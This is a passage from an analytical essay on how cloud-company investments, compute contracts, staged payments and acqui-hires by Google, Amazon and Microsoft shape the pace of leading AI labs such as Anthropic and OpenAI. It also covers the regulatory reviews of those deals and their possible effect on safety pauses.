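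In the Inflection case, Microsoft's earlier stake mattered less than its hiring of almost the whole team, whose technology it also licensed. The CMA decided that a team with its know-how counts as a business, so hiring one can be a merger. It cleared the deal because Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had few British users and its models were not strong competitors. A cloud company can absorb a struggling lab this way without buying it, which would remove a competitor more completely than any minority stake would.

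The Amazon decision is the least informative about control. Anthropic's British sales were below £70 million and the two companies together had less than a quarter of any relevant market, so the CMA did not need to decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic. It made no finding either way. The CMA did decide this question for Google, and found that Google's non-voting shares, its loans, and its agreements to supply computing power and distribute Claude together did not give it material influence.

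The CMA concluded that Microsoft had acquired material influence over OpenAI in 2019. The authority normally has four months to challenge a deal after it becomes public, so by 2023 it could act only if Microsoft's influence had grown into de facto control. The CMA spent over a year examining this, including Microsoft's part in Altman's return and changes in January 2025 that made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft for computing power. It decided that Microsoft did not control OpenAI's commercial policy. Joel Bamford, the CMA's head of mergers, warned against reading the decision as clearing the partnership of competition concerns. The European Commission had concluded in June 2024 that Microsoft had not gained lasting control of OpenAI, but the European test does not cover weaker influence.

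Microsoft's early position at OpenAI is therefore the only one of the five in which a regulator found that a minority investor could influence a lab that kept operating independently. Microsoft was then OpenAI's largest backer and exclusive cloud supplier, but its influence had already started to weaken when the CMA published its decision.

Anthropic was much smaller when the decisions about it were made, and Google had paid in only a little over $2 billion by November 2024. The size test would probably no longer exempt a deal from review, because the sales threshold since January 2025 has been £100 million (roughly $130 million), which is less than 3 percent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue. A new British review would probably depend only on whether the investor has material influence over Anthropic.

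Under its guidance, the CMA may examine any shareholding of 15 percent or more, and sometimes smaller ones. Google's contract limits its stake in Anthropic to 14.99 percent, just below that level, which may be a coincidence. Google's additional investment has not brought it voting rights, and Anthropic now has more sources of funding. By the CMA's reasoning, Google's direct influence over Anthropic may be weaker now than in 2024, even though its investment is more than ten times as large.

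### The attempt to make Google sell

In August 2024 a federal judge, Amit Mehta, ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. That November the US Justice Department proposed that Google sell its stakes in AI companies whose products might compete with search, which would have included its stake in Anthropic.

Anthropic objected when the US Justice Department, in its search antitrust case, demanded that Google sell its AI investments. It said that losing Google as an investor would hurt it and weaken competition. In March 2025 the department withdrew the demand, saying that a ban on AI investments could have unintended effects in a fast-changing industry. It asked instead for advance notice of Google's future AI investments. Judge Amit Mehta's September 2025 decision on remedies left Google's stake in Anthropic in place.

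The department originally worried that an owner might get a potential rival to compete less hard. Someone worried about an AI race might want that. Competition authorities ask whether a stake reduces rivalry, and treat less rivalry as harm, so they would not object to an investor whose money made labs compete harder. Their decision to leave a stake alone is therefore not evidence that the stake is safe.

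### Pressure without votes

Two disputes in 2026 tested what Anthropic's investors could do informally. The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted AI companies to allow all lawful military uses of their models. Anthropic refused to let Claude power autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to label Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", which he said would force government contractors to stop using its technology.

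Some investors tried to contain Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. CNA's *Anthropic investors push to de-escalate Pentagon clash over AI safeguards, sources say* reports that Amodei discussed it with Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, and other large investors, and that some investors contacted the administration. Seven people familiar with the talks said that investors repeated their support but asked for a solution because they feared the dispute would drive away business customers. Some investors were frustrated with how Amodei had dealt with officials, but some also said that he could not be seen to give in without alienating staff and customers who had been drawn to Anthropic by his position.

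Amazon's public and private conduct differed. A trade group that includes Amazon, Nvidia and OpenAI wrote to object to the possible designation, without naming Anthropic, according to *Big Tech Group Supports Anthropic in Pentagon Fight* (The Japan News, 2026). But Jassy declined to take Anthropic's side when the subject came up in a meeting with Hegseth, two people told Reed Albergotti. Albergotti's *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* (2026) reports that other investors also kept quiet, though one said Anthropic had asked for silence.

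OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Defense Department on the day of Hegseth's threat. Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) shows that Amazon signed its commitment to invest in OpenAI the same day. Nothing suggests that the events were connected. But an investor with shares in both labs loses less when one takes a contract that the other gave up, so it has less reason to defend the lab that refused. Shared ownership may therefore have made that lab's restraint harder to maintain.

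Anthropic kept its limits that spring despite the pressure. By October it was asking a full federal appeals court to rehear a 2–1 ruling on the designation (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). Amazon had no votes it could use to press for a compromise, and Anthropic could raise money elsewhere, so a cloud investor that wanted a compromise could do little more than ask.

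Three months later Amazon had a much larger effect through the government. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a version of its more powerful Mythos model with safeguards added for public release. According to *Ett telefonsamtal från största investeraren utlöste Anthropics kris* (Colliander, 2026), which summarises a Fortune investigation, Jassy used an already scheduled call with the White House on 11 June to raise a vulnerability that Amazon's researchers had found. *Amazon's CEO reportedly triggered the government crackdown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Jassy told officials that researchers had used Fable 5 to get information for cyberattacks.

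On 12 June the administration used export controls to order Anthropic to block foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off worldwide.

Accounts differ on how much Jassy's call mattered. A person who spoke to Reuters said he was one of several technology leaders who raised concerns that week, according to The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown*. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the government acted only after deciding that Anthropic had not done enough to fix the problem. Anthropic replied that the method revealed only limited flaws, which other public models could also find. Amazon said governments regularly ask large cloud providers about security, according to Techzine's *Amazon warned government about Anthropic models*.

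Amazon's motive is hard to judge. It sells Claude and owns a large part of Anthropic, so taking the models offline cost it money, but it also owns part of OpenAI and sells its own models. A real security concern explains the call well enough, and any capable customer could have tested a model that was already on sale. Jassy's standing with officials probably came from running one of the world's largest cloud businesses, and he would have had it even if Amazon owned no Anthropic shares.

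### What an investor learns, and who else hears it

An investor that knows what a lab will do next can affect the race without giving the lab any instructions. The FTC's staff found that the partnerships could give cloud companies access to AI models, development methods, confidential plans for chips designed with the lab, and figures on customers' usage and revenue. One cloud company described this information as a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure". A lab must order computing power years ahead, so its supplier can estimate the size of its future training runs well before any competitor can.

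The cloud companies also wanted to learn how to build models. One wrote internally that partnering with a lab would let it "more quickly learn the 'art' of refining" such models, and that waiting for its own models to mature was a risk. FTC staff warned that cloud companies could use what they learned to develop models that compete with their partners'.

Information could also travel between two outside labs through a cloud company that works with both. Amazon plans data centres for OpenAI and Anthropic and sells both companies' models, and Microsoft holds a licence to OpenAI's technology and a small stake in Anthropic. A cloud company employee who knows both labs' plans might influence one of them without passing on a document, perhaps by hinting that it should order more chips. There is no public evidence that a cloud company has passed one lab's secrets to another.

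Better information could calm a race if both sides had it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can keep to a safe pace only if each would quickly notice the other speeding up. But a cloud investor's view is one-sided. Google can see some of Anthropic's plans, while Anthropic has no similar view of DeepMind's. Anthropic couldn't check that Google was keeping to an informal truce, so it would have little reason to join one. If methods reached DeepMind through the partnership, they would speed up its research without giving either company a reason to hold back.

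Companies usually try to prevent leaks with confidentiality clauses and internal barriers between teams. Amazon says that model developers on Bedrock can't access the accounts where their models run or see customers' prompts. This protects customers from the labs, but it doesn't stop Amazon from learning how fast each lab's sales are growing.

In 2025 testimony, Altman denied that OpenAI had told investors in its 2024 round not to fund competitors at all. He said it had warned investors with continuing access to its confidential information that they would lose that access if they made more than passive investments in a competitor. A stake without voting rights might count as passive even if the investor also supplies the competitor's chips.

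Barriers between teams work best for technical details, such as how a model was trained, because few people need to know those details. They work much less well for information about size and timing, which a cloud company needs to decide where to build and who gets chips. They also don't apply to chief executives. Jassy oversees Amazon's cloud business, its own models and its investments, and Sundar Pichai oversees Google Cloud, DeepMind and the stake in Anthropic. The FTC's staff listed information sharing between these parts of the cloud companies as a question for further study.

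## How computing contracts and staged payments reward speed

A cloud company can affect an AI lab's pace even without voting rights, through the terms on which it sells the lab computing power and pays out its investment. Under these terms, the cloud company earns more when the lab grows, and the lab takes on bills it may struggle to pay unless it grows.

### Following one dollar

If Amazon invests a dollar in Anthropic and Anthropic spends it on Amazon's cloud, Amazon gets the dollar back as revenue, less the cost of running the chips, and keeps its shares. Anthropic uses the chips to develop Claude and run it for customers. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was 1.72 times its spending on compute and infrastructure, according to the research firm Sacra.

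Many of those sales pass through the cloud companies, which bill the customer, keep a fee and send Anthropic the rest. Hindustan Times reported that these companies handled 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023. At that rate, about 83 cents of the $1.72 would go through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

In 2025 the cloud companies kept about 16 cents of each dollar of Anthropic's sales through them, according to an estimate in Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Their share has probably risen. Anthropic's fees to sales partners grew by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026, when its sales through the clouds were about $7.8 billion. If the cloud companies received all those fees, they kept about 35 cents per dollar, but some of the money may have gone to other partners. Based on these figures,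 the three companies receive between 13 and 29 cents in fees from $1.72 of sales.

Amazon also gains when its Anthropic shares rise in value. At the offering price of $83, Anthropic's outstanding shares were worth about $1.1 trillion, or 16 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. If buyers kept paying that multiple, another dollar of yearly revenue would add about $2.36 to the value of Amazon's 14.6 percent stake. This paper gain is far larger than a year's fee on the same dollar. Amazon recorded a gain of $16.8 billion on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026 alone (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*).

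The New York Times' *Google commits to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic* calls such arrangements "circular deals" because the labs spend investors' money on the investors' own chips and computing. Google has paid or promised about $43 billion to Anthropic, and Amazon has paid or promised about $33 billion, but each amount covers only roughly a third of what Anthropic must spend with that company. Customers and other investors have to provide the rest, so Anthropic needs sales to keep growing.

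Google has also guaranteed rent on data centres. The Straits Times' *Google's backstops underpin $45 billion chip deal for Anthropic* reports that Google backed Anthropic's leases at five sites, which helped Anthropic obtain $35 billion worth of Google-designed chips. Google could owe up to $44 billion across ten data-centre projects if tenants defaulted on every lease, according to The Decoder's *Google moves billions in Anthropic chip risk off its balance sheet*. These guarantees let Google sell more chips and give it another reason to want Anthropic to earn enough to pay its rent.

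### Why it pays when several labs grow at once

A shareholder in two rival labs gains little when one gets ahead at the other's expense, but a supplier earns more whenever either lab buys more computing. If OpenAI and Anthropic each rent another $10 billion of chips from Amazon to get ahead, and neither succeeds, Amazon has still sold $20 billion of computing. As a part-owner of both labs, Amazon also bears some of that cost through their lower profits.

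Suppose a cloud company makes 30 cents of profit on each dollar of computing it sells, and a lab spends an extra dollar on computing that brings in no extra sales. If the cloud company owns 10 percent of the lab, its share of the lab's loss is 10 cents. It earns that back if the lab buys a third of the extra computing from it. In general, the company gains from the extra spending if its share of the extra computing is larger than its ownership share divided by 0.30.

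| Cloud company and lab | Latest known stake | Share of the extra computing at which it breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon and OpenAI, first payment only | 1.8% | 6% |
| Google and Anthropic | 13.4% | 45% |
| Amazon and Anthropic | 14.6% | 49% |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | 27% | 90% |

A cloud company with a small stake and a large contract can therefore profit from a wasteful race, while a large owner usually loses unless it supplies most of the chips. Amazon has more reason to welcome rivalry because of its deal with OpenAI than Microsoft, which has a larger stake. The 30 cents of profit on computing is an assumption, and a lower profit would raise every figure in the last column.

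The example also assumes that the extra spending is entirely wasted. As long as more computing brings in more customers, owners and suppliers both gain and neither has a reason to hold back. Capacity limits the gain too, because until a cloud company with full data centres builds more, it can only raise its prices.

The cloud companies already depend on the growth of several labs. In spring 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for about half of the $2 trillion in future sales that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle had under contract, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic commits $200 billion to Google Cloud over five years*. Observer's *Dario Amodei's $518 Billion Bet Gives AI's Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026) notes that Anthropic's contract strengthens Microsoft's position "regardless of which model maker pulls ahead".

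### Bills that stay the same if a lab slows down

A minimum spending commitment requires a lab to pay for a set amount of computing, even if it doesn't use it all. Anthropic's minimums grew while it was preparing to sell shares. The table, in billions of dollars, compares a confidential draft that Reuters saw in September 2026 with the public prospectus from October and the amended version from 2 November.

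| Supplier | September draft | October prospectus | November amendment | Contract ends | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 111.1 | 114.5 | 121.3 | July 2033 | 16.5 |
| Amazon | 110.0 | 110.0 | 110.0 | April 2036 | 11.0 |
| Microsoft | 31.4 | 44.9 | 44.9 | Mid-2033 | 6.7 |
| Total | 252.5 | 269.4 | 276.2 | | 34.2 |

The yearly averages come from Sean (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. Actual payments may rise or fall over time. The figures exclude further Google chips for 2028 to 2031, which Anthropic expects to cost $125 billion to $150 billion.

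If Anthropic spends less than it promised Google, "we must pay Google the difference", according to the draft quoted in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. Anthropic's contract with Amazon has similar terms. According to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic can end any of the three contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach. Anthropic can also drop capacity that Microsoft doesn't deliver.

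A lab with an ordinary rental contract can lower its bill by cutting back on research. If the contract sets a minimum spend, cuts below that minimum save nothing, and the lab still pays for chips it leaves idle. The minimum gives Anthropic a reason to use its chips, but it can use them for anything, including serving customers, safety research or faster capability research.

Suppliers can offer contracts that are easier to cancel. Anthropic agreed to rent up to $120.5 billion of computing from SpaceX's AI business, at about $3.1 billion a month once all of it is running. Zinner reports that either side can cancel with 90 days' notice from early 2027. Anthropic could then cut its yearly spending by about $37 billion within months, which is more than the three hyperscalers' minimums combined. The supplier could also withdraw the chips with the same notice.

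OpenAI has made larger promises and disclosed less about them. As part of its October 2025 reorganisation, it agreed to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The next month it agreed to buy $38 billion of computing from Amazon over seven years, and in February 2026 it added $100 billion over eight years. The companies announced these totals without the cancellation and shortfall terms that Anthropic had to disclose, so it is unclear whether OpenAI has more or less room to cut back than Anthropic.

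If OpenAI spread its Azure purchases to 2032, when Microsoft's licence to its models ends, they would average about $36 billion a year. Amazon's contracts would add about $18 billion a year. Together, even without OpenAI's $300 billion contract with Oracle, they would exceed the roughly $45 billion that OpenAI expected to spend on servers in 2026, according to The Decoder.

### How tight the pressure is

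Anthropic's contracts with the three hyperscalers require it to spend an average of at least $34 billion a year, more than seven times its 2025 revenue. But its revenue reached $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a yearly pace of about $68 billion, and the minimums equal about half of that. Anthropic was already spending about $39 billion a year on compute and infrastructure, so the minimums alone put little pressure on it.

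Across all its contracts, Anthropic owed $69.8 billion for the 12 months after September 2026, slightly more than a year of revenue at the third quarter's pace. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that Anthropic's five biggest computing deals will cost about $103 billion a year on average once suppliers deliver everything.

In the third quarter, Anthropic spent 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing. To keep that ratio with a $103 billion computing bill, it would need about $177 billion in yearly revenue, 2.6 times its third-quarter pace. Its revenue grew 47 percent in the third quarter, down from almost 150 percent the quarter before. It would reach the required yearly pace in less than eight months if it kept growing by 47 percent a quarter, but would need two and a half years at 10 percent. Most of its revenue comes from models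 less than six months old, so the need for more sales also pushes it to release new models.

Anthropic has large reserves to help it withstand this pressure. At the end of September, it had about $147 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit, according to Sean, and the listing brought in about $107 billion more. This money could cover the next year's commitments more than three times over, even without any sales. A year's pause would therefore not bankrupt the company, although it might lose customers. A pause of several years could bankrupt it, because more than $800 billion of its commitments come due after that first year.

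### What the lab must do to get the next payment

In a staged payment, the investor holds back part of the money until the lab meets set conditions. Google and Amazon described these conditions vaguely when they announced their investments in April 2026. According to ITPro's *Google once again ramps up funding for Anthropic*, Google's further $30 billion depended on performance milestones and Amazon's further $20 billion on "certain commercial milestones". Anthropic blacked out the exact thresholds in the contracts it later published, but its prospectus describes the types of condition.

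| Money still available | Condition | What the condition rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Google to Anthropic: up to $20 billion in June 2026, about $10 billion after the listing | Revenue over the preceding 12 months, and terms in certain computing deals with other companies | Sales, and probably more computing |
| Amazon to Anthropic: up to $15 billion, in parts of $5 billion | Set levels of computing capacity under the two companies' contracts | More computing |
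| Broadcom to Anthropic: up to $42 billion in notes | Anthropic can use them only to pay its chip rent | More computing |
| Amazon to OpenAI: up to $35 billion | Not published in full; press reports named a stock-market listing or artificial general intelligence | A share sale, or speed |

None of the conditions Anthropic must meet sets a required level of model capability. Google's revenue condition rewards speed indirectly, because new models bring in most of the sales. But it is less strict than it sounds, because it counts a full year of revenue. Anthropic's revenue for the 12 months to September 2026 was at most $37 billion. Even if sales stayed at the third quarter's level, the 12-month figure would rise to about $68 billion over the next year. Zinner reports that Anthropic has beaten these targets before, and that Google may defer the money if Anthropic misses one.

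Amazon's condition concerns growth in Anthropic's computing, whatever Anthropic uses it for. Anthropic could use all the new chips to serve customers and still qualify, but most would probably go to research, since serving customers made up less than a third of its computing bill in the first half of 2026.

Broadcom's notes make it easier for Anthropic to rent chips before it has the revenue to pay for them. The notes normally carry 9 percent interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt each quarter instead of collecting it in cash. A $1 billion note grows to about $1.56 billion after five years. Anthropic can get chips sooner, but it owes more later and will need higher revenue to repay the debt.

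If press reports are right, the condition on Amazon's OpenAI money could be the only condition that rewards capability directly. A payment for reaching artificial general intelligence would reward OpenAI for getting there sooner, unless the contract also required it to show that the system was safe. A payment for a stock-market listing would reward capability less directly, because a lab can list without better models, though it may want impressive ones to show investors.

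None of the reported conditions rewards safety, and none lets a lab suspend its payments during a safety pause. The redacted sections could contain such a term. But the prospectus lists revenue and computing capacity as conditions even though the thresholds are secret, so it would probably also list a safety condition that could hold back billions.

A lab can still pause some of its work under these terms. Anthropic's prospectus disclosed a month-long pause in AI training, according to a headline in Hindustan Times. A month is short compared with contracts of up to ten years, and Anthropic could use the freed chips for other work. A longer halt would hurt revenue and put Google's remaining payments at risk.

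These staged payments are now a weak incentive for Anthropic. The roughly $25 billion that Google and Amazon still had to pay after the listing was about a tenth of the cash and credit Anthropic could draw on. In April, their $50 billion in conditional payments was about 11 times Anthropic's 2025 revenue. The same terms would put much more pressure on a younger lab with no other large backer.

### Whether labs would expand anyway

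Defenders of these deals argue that demand for AI came first and the contracts followed. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* reports that Anthropic scrambled for computing because it had not expected so much demand for its programming tool, Claude Code, and another product, Cowork. Mint's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it had "significantly underestimated" its needs in the past, which held back the development and release of its products. If the shortage was slowing Anthropic down, it had a reason to buy chips even without an investor's encouragement.

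Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, concludes from Anthropic's expansion that money is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in computing. If so, the cloud companies' investments may have affected who supplied Anthropic more than how much computing it bought.

Long-term computing contracts can also make a lab less hurried. A lab that has secured its chips for several years doesn't need to rush out a model to impress investors before its next funding round. Long contracts also let suppliers build ahead of demand, so labs may spend less time competing for the few chips available at short notice. Anthropic faced such a shortage in the third quarter, when spending $5 billion on short-term computing reduced its profit margin, according to Sacra.

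These arguments explain why Anthropic signed the contracts better than they explain how it will behave under them. While demand exceeds supply, the minimums change little because Anthropic would use the chips anyway. They matter most when demand weakens or when a lab wants to slow down for safety reasons, so evidence from a boom isn't enough to determine how much pressure the contracts create. Most of Anthropic's computing also went to training, research and internal use, which customer demand doesn't directly explain.

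The contracts may also be less binding than they look. Corey Quinn, a specialist in cloud costs, considers it almost certain that Amazon and Anthropic will renegotiate their ten-year deal long before it ends, Mint reported. Amazon would have good reason to agree if refusing would ruin a lab it partly owned. But Anthropic would be asking a competitor for relief and couldn't count on getting it.

### When several labs sign the same terms

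An investor that funded only one lab could set the same minimums and milestones. These terms could still push the lab to grow, but the lab would face less pressure from rivals with similar contracts. If the lab released its next model six months late, some of its customers would probably wait.

When two labs sign computing contracts, each has paid for chips in advance and can serve another customer at little extra cost, so both have a reason to cut prices or release better models to fill their capacity. If demand falls short, each can meet its contract minimum by taking customers from the other. The contracts increase rivalry even if the total amount of computing is the same as in the single bet.

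Contracts with several labs also protect the cloud company if one lab slows down out of caution. Suppose Anthropic owes Amazon $11 billion for a year but uses only $6 billion of computing because of a pause. It still owes the full amount. If its customers switch to OpenAI, and OpenAI rents $5 billion more from Amazon than its own minimum, Amazon receives $16 billion, not counting that minimum. With a contract only with Anthropic, it would receive $11 billion.

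Amazon would lose some of this gain because its Anthropic shares would probably fall in value, and it owns much less of OpenAI. Still, Anthropic would lose more by pausing than it would if no well-supplied rival were ready to take its customers.

A cloud company with contracts with several labs could also make a joint pause cheaper by suspending all their minimum spending commitments at once. No reported contract contains such a term.

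## The investor's own lab and the bidding between investors

Google, Amazon and Microsoft add two kinds of rivalry that a purely financial investor wouldn't. Their own labs compete with the labs they fund, and the three companies compete with one another for the labs' business. Either rivalry could speed up AI development even if no investor asked a lab to hurry.

### Who gets the chips

Google divides its AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), between DeepMind, its own products such as Search, and outside customers. Anthropic is one of the largest of those customers. In October 2025 it arranged to use up to one million TPUs, which need more than a gigawatt of power, and in April 2026 it added 3.5 gigawatts of capacity starting in 2027, according to ITPro's *Anthropic pens multi-gigawatt TPU deal with Google and Broadcom*.

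Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in an interview published in October 2026 that the company allocates computing first to DeepMind's most advanced research, then plans for its other businesses, including the cloud commitments it has already signed. He called this "forgoing short-term revenues", according to EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026), but didn't say how much revenue Google gave up or how much capacity DeepMind received. Anthropic's signed contract probably puts it behind DeepMind but ahead of new customers, who Pichai said would struggle to get capacity for 2027.

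Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, was less inclined to see a conflict. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Google Cloud CEO Thomas Kurian About the Agentic Moment*, he was asked whether it was still a win for Google if Anthropic took deals from Gemini. He said that labs' spending on TPUs helps pay for Google's own research, and that "we don't see it as a zero sum". Outside orders also lower Google's cost per chip, and outside customers can use TPUs that would otherwise sit idle at night.

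The two accounts can both be true if they cover different periods. Pichai said that today's computing supply reflects decisions he made in 2024, so DeepMind can't use the chips that Anthropic is using now. Over two or three years, however, Anthropic's orders can pay for chips that Google wouldn't otherwise have built.

Suppose that Google moves a tenth of DeepMind's research chips to a lab that has half as many as DeepMind. On Gan's assumption that pace rises with the square root of research compute, DeepMind slows down by about 5 percent and the smaller lab speeds up by about 10 percent. Their combined pace rises by only about 1 percent, but the smaller lab goes from 29 percent slower than DeepMind to 18 percent slower. While chips are scarce, sharing them mainly brings the labs closer together, and in the model by Armstrong and his colleagues, a narrower gap leaves the leader less room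 for safety.

The Los Angeles Times article *Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit* (2026) reports that computing power is short within Google too, and that some of its researchers feel they lose out to paying customers. Andrew Dai, then a researcher at DeepMind, found that Gemini couldn't tell from photographs who was winning a board game. He decided he would never get enough computing power at Google to fix this, and left to found a start-up, Elorian. He also said that in 2024 a large training run led Google to pause some research projects for about three months.

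This doesn't contradict Pichai, because Google can put Gemini first while leaving little computing power for DeepMind's experiments. But Google may try fewer methods as a result. Other researchers have also left to start labs, including the founders of Reflection AI and Ricursive Intelligence. Anna Goldie of Ricursive said she had obtained about as much computing power outside Google as the company had offered her to stay. A shortage of computing power inside a large lab can therefore add competitors, at least while investors are willing to fund them.

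Microsoft has faced a similar choice. Kurian's interviewer, Ben Thompson, said that Microsoft had given its Azure cloud less capacity because the company needed the computing power itself. This doesn't show that Microsoft put its MAI group first, since its own products also run models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Anthropic told investors that the cloud companies, which invest in it and compete with it, could favour their own models. They also have "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms", according to Hindustan Times. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic also warned they could restrict its computing or charge more for it. Signed contracts limit that risk for capacity Anthropic has already bought. Anthropic is more exposed when it needs extra chips, because moving its work to other suppliers would be expensive and slow.

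### Whether the outside stake makes the in-house lab try less

A company that profits when a rival lab wins could treat its own lab as a fallback and spend less on it, or it could see the rival's success as a reason to spend more. Amazon fits the first description best. A year after the first Nova models appeared, Matt Garman, the head of Amazon Web Services (AWS), was still arguing that Amazon was a top-tier AI competitor, according to Axios (2025). Amazon has since closed its AGI Lab. It can tolerate a weaker lab because it sells other companies' models whether or not Nova succeeds.

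Google has responded more like a company under pressure. The Los Angeles Times reports that Google turned to models that write computer code after competitors showed that such models could make money. In June 2026, when Axios judged Anthropic to be ahead in the race, Google was planning to raise $80 billion for its AI buildout. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, told Fortune (2026) that Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain in 2023 partly because even Google didn't have enough computing power for two labs.

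If Google's money and chips helped Anthropic take the lead in coding, and that lead made DeepMind work faster, then Google's stake sped up the field beyond its effect on Anthropic. The evidence that Anthropic's lead made DeepMind work faster is weaker than the evidence that Google helped Anthropic take the lead. OpenAI also sells a successful coding tool, so Google would have had a reason to respond even without Anthropic. The $80 billion doesn't measure DeepMind's effort either. Pichai said in April that half of Google's capital spending was going to the cloud business, which serves Anthropic.

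Microsoft had a different reason to build its own models. By autumn 2023 it already wanted to depend less on OpenAI, according to *Microsoft and Anthropic Form Alliance*. Its stake in OpenAI gave it a share of the profits but couldn't guarantee that OpenAI would keep supplying what Microsoft's products needed. The more successful OpenAI became, the more this dependence mattered. Hedging this way adds a lab to the race, even if the new lab starts well behind.

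### Taking a rival's team in-house

Microsoft built much of its new lab from Inflection, a start-up it had funded. In March 2024, nine months after helping to lead Inflection's $1.3 billion funding round, Microsoft hired two of the founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, and most of the 70 staff. It also agreed to pay Inflection $650 million, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pay Inflection AI $650 Million After Hiring Staff* (2024).

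South China Morning Post's *Microsoft to pay Inflection AI US$650 million after hiring most of staff* reports that about $620 million of the payment was for a licence to Inflection's models, and about $30 million was for Inflection to waive any legal rights over the hiring. Microsoft and Inflection also renegotiated a $140 million credit line that had helped Inflection pay for its operations and for Microsoft's services, according to Maginative's *Microsoft Reportedly Paying Inflection $650 Million for AI Talent and Tech*.

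The licence wasn't exclusive, so Inflection could still sell its technology to other cloud companies. According to The Decoder, the fee was excessive for models that couldn't compete with those of OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. The fee makes more sense as payment for the team and as a settlement with Inflection's other investors. Lessin, Mascarenhas and Holmes reported in *Microsoft Agreed to Pay Inflection $650 Million While Hiring Its Staff* that Microsoft didn't want people to see the deal as an acquisition.

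Inflection used Microsoft's payment and its remaining cash to compensate its investors, according to *Microsoft Absorbs Inflection*. Investors in the 2023 round were due $1.10 for each dollar they put in, and those in the first major round were due $1.50. Repaying the whole 2023 round of $1.3 billion at $1.10 per dollar would cost $1.43 billion, more than twice what Microsoft paid. Inflection kept its name and the right to sell its models, but Fortune (2024) reported that it moved away from the consumer version of its chatbot, Pi. Under a new chief executive, it turned to business customers.

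The UK competition authority, which cleared the deal, regarded development staff as the core of any business that builds AI models or chatbots, according to TechRepublic's *UK Regulator Deems Microsoft and Inflection AI’s Partnership a Merger*. Most of what made Inflection a possible competitor therefore moved to Microsoft with the staff. Microsoft's first large in-house text model came 17 months later. The number of labs trying to build leading models stayed about the same, but Inflection's team now worked for a much richer company.

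Amazon and Google made similar deals that summer, with Adept, which built AI agents, and Character.AI, which ran a popular app of chatbot characters.

| | Inflection and Microsoft | Adept and Amazon | Character.AI and Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | March 2024 | June 2024 | August 2024 |
| Reported payment | About $650 million | About $330 million | About $2.7 billion |
| Who moved | Two founders and most of the 70 staff | Chief executive David Luan, other founders and much of the team | Both founders and about 30 of roughly 130 staff |
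| What the start-up kept | Its models and a business for companies | A small team and its agent software | Its chatbot app and most of its staff |

Google gained the most experienced researcher, Noam Shazeer, a founder of Character.AI who had helped invent the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, before leaving Google in 2021. After his return he became one of Gemini's technical leads. The deal strengthened Google, one of the leaders in the race, and removed a competitor, because Character.AI stopped trying to build its own leading models. Its interim chief executive told the Financial Times that October that training them had become too expensive.

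Luan ran Amazon's new AGI Lab, which lasted less than two years, so any long-term effect on Amazon's models is harder to see. The US Federal Trade Commission began looking into the Adept deal in July 2024, according to Digitpatrox.

These deals may also make it easier to fund new labs. Investors in Inflection's 2023 round were due a 10 percent gain within a year, even though the start-up had lost its founders and most of its staff. If investors expect a cloud company to rescue a new lab that struggles, backing it will seem less risky.

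### Why Microsoft first backed OpenAI

Cloud companies were competing well before they owned parts of the same labs. In 2019 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, sent a four-page email titled "Thoughts on OpenAI" to chief executive Satya Nadella and Bill Gates (Confino, 2024). Scott admitted that he had been "highly dismissive" at first. Quartz quotes him as writing that he "got very, very worried" when he looked at the gaps between Google's ability to train models and Microsoft's.

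Scott thought that Gmail's sentence completion was "getting scarily good". He wrote that Microsoft had very capable researchers but had limited their ambitions, according to The Decoder, and that it was several years behind its competitors in the scale of its machine learning. Nadella forwarded the email to Amy Hood, the finance chief, to explain "why I want us to do this", according to OODA Loop (2024). Microsoft announced its first investment in OpenAI that July.

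The email is good evidence of motive because Scott wrote it privately at the time, and it became public only in 2024, through the US government's search case against Google. But large parts remain blacked out, and Microsoft may also have wanted OpenAI as a cloud customer.

Microsoft was backing only one outside lab, so two companies that each backed a single lab could still push each other to spend more. When investors own parts of several labs, two of them may also compete over the same lab, which can then use one investor's offer to get a better one from the other.

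### April 2026

Anthropic had two such investors in April 2026. Early that month it agreed with Google and Broadcom on the additional TPU capacity. Amazon then offered to invest up to $25 billion, and on the Friday of the same week Anthropic confirmed Google's offer of up to $40 billion, according to Mint. Together the two companies offered up to $65 billion within a week, $15 billion of it immediately.

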